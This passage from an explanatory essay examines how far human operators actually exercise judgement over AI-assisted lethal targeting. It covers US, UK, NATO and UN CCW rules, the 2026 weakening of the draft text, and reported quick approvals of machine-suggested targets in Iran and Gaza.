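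A state could also combine certification and engagement by certifying the weapon and its operators as a pair, using recorded watches that contain known errors. It might require them to stop at least 90% of wrong strikes in the third hour, while stopping no more than a set share of correct ones. If the software met that standard alone, that would answer Cummings's question. Otherwise, the test would show how much the operator added.

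### What official rules ask of the operator

The January 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". Trained operators must be able to understand the interface, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off. These are conditions for engagement, but a design can allow judgement without the operator exercising any.

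British policy since 2022 has called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, implements the policy's ethical principles, which include human responsibility and an adequate understanding of the system. NATO's 2021 principles call for "appropriate human-machine interaction" and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The word "appropriate" can apply to both a missile defence gun and a drone over a village, but it doesn't set a standard that an inspector could measure.

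The UN group's rolling text of December 2025 is more detailed. The table applies its main measures to the watch over the road.

| What states should do | What it could mean for the operator | What the text leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Have a human assess the legal obligations | Someone considers whether striking the truck is lawful | Whether this happens for each strike or once per mission |
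| Make sure the weapon can be deactivated in a timely manner | The operator has a veto or an off switch | How many seconds count as timely |
| Train operators in the system's capabilities and limits | The operator knows when the software tends to be wrong | How much training, and how often |
| Provide understandable interfaces | The operator can see why the software chose the truck | Who must understand it, and how quickly |
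| Prevent and reduce automation bias "as much as possible" | The operator does not defer too readily | How much deference is too much |

The text names automation bias, which suggests that the negotiators knew a person in the loop might simply agree with the machine. But a state could claim to have met that clause with a one-hour lecture. The text does not require tests of whether operators catch wrong proposals, and it sets no minimum decision time, maximum watch length or other measurable standard of engagement.

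Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) criticises the text under consultation for not clearly prohibiting weapons that lack human judgement and control, although it tells states to preserve both.

### What happened to the text in 2026

In July the draft still contained a requirement for human judgement and control, with four specific measures for putting it into practice. The ICRC urged states to keep that detail. In early September nearly 130 countries agreed on a text, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

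Later that month the Washington Post reported that the United States and Russia had forced out several safeguards, including a requirement for humans to review targets that AI had selected (IANS, *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, 2026). The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks (NV, *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement*, 2026). The review requirement would have come closer than anything else in the talks to demanding an engaged person, although a two-second glance might have satisfied it.

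The word order also changed, from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment", so "human" no longer explicitly describes the control. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece told the final session that it preferred the original but could accept the new version because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

The agreed definition matters more for an operator with a veto. It covers a combination of weapons and other technology capable of identifying, selecting and attacking a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A vehicle under management by consent therefore seems to fall outside the definition, even if the person approving its strikes is Operator A. A vehicle under management by exception seems to fall within it, even if the operator is watching intently. Since the definition depends on whether a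 person intervenes, and a thoughtless click is an intervention, an armed force could exempt a weapon from the rules by adding an "approve" key.

The word "capable" may limit that loophole. A vehicle that can switch between the two modes, as Patriot could, is capable of striking on its own in either mode. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that the word could widen the definition greatly, to include sensors and software that might feed into an autonomous weapon. It is unclear whether the negotiators intended this.

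A review conference in November was meant to decide what to do with the text. A majority of states wanted to negotiate a binding protocol, but the CCW works by consensus. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened overnight. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included the prohibitions.

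According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the experts have until the end of 2028 to draft the instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Nothing changes for operators in the meantime. The United States and Russia can each block a stricter text, so any measurable standard of engagement is more likely to come first from a national force or an alliance.

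### Approving targets in Iran and Gaza

The dispute has become practical in the 2026 war with Iran, where, according to Airwars, US Central Command has used several AI tools to suggest targets in real time. The US military says that humans make the final decision. But in September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

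The people who approve these targets are mostly staff in targeting cells, not vehicle operators. They do not watch a quiet road for three hours, so boredom is less of a danger for them than the number of targets they have to review. But their task is much like an operator's under management by consent.

Operators may have little time to check each targeting decision. A US admiral said that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, and that a team of 20 had outperformed the 2,000-strong cell behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people divided 1,000 decisions an hour between them, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. No one has said that the team works at that rate, and many of the decisions may be to dismiss a target, but a team that size can't check everything carefully at the speed the software allows.

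An Israeli intelligence source described even shorter reviews in Gaza. He said that he spent 20 seconds on each target from Lavender, a system that at one stage had marked 37,000 people as possible targets, and that he added nothing except "a stamp of approval". The Israeli military disputes this, saying that such systems are only tools and that analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot tell who is right from one anonymous account and an official description of the rules. A short approval also does not prove that nobody judged the case, since an analyst who had studied a target for weeks might need only 20 seconds to confirm it. Such prior study is less plausible when someone approves dozens of names a day from a computer-generated list.

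To support its assurance about Iran, the US military could publish how long reviewers take, what they see besides the software's recommendation and how often they catch errors in tests, but it may not have the records. In February 2024 an American strike on a parked car in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. An official had said that machine learning helped to identify the targets of that night's strikes. When Airwars and The Independent asked about al-Rawi's death, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had played any part, and then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the official had described. Without knowing whether machine learning helped to identify the target, investigators cannot assess whether the person who approved the strike relied too heavily on it.
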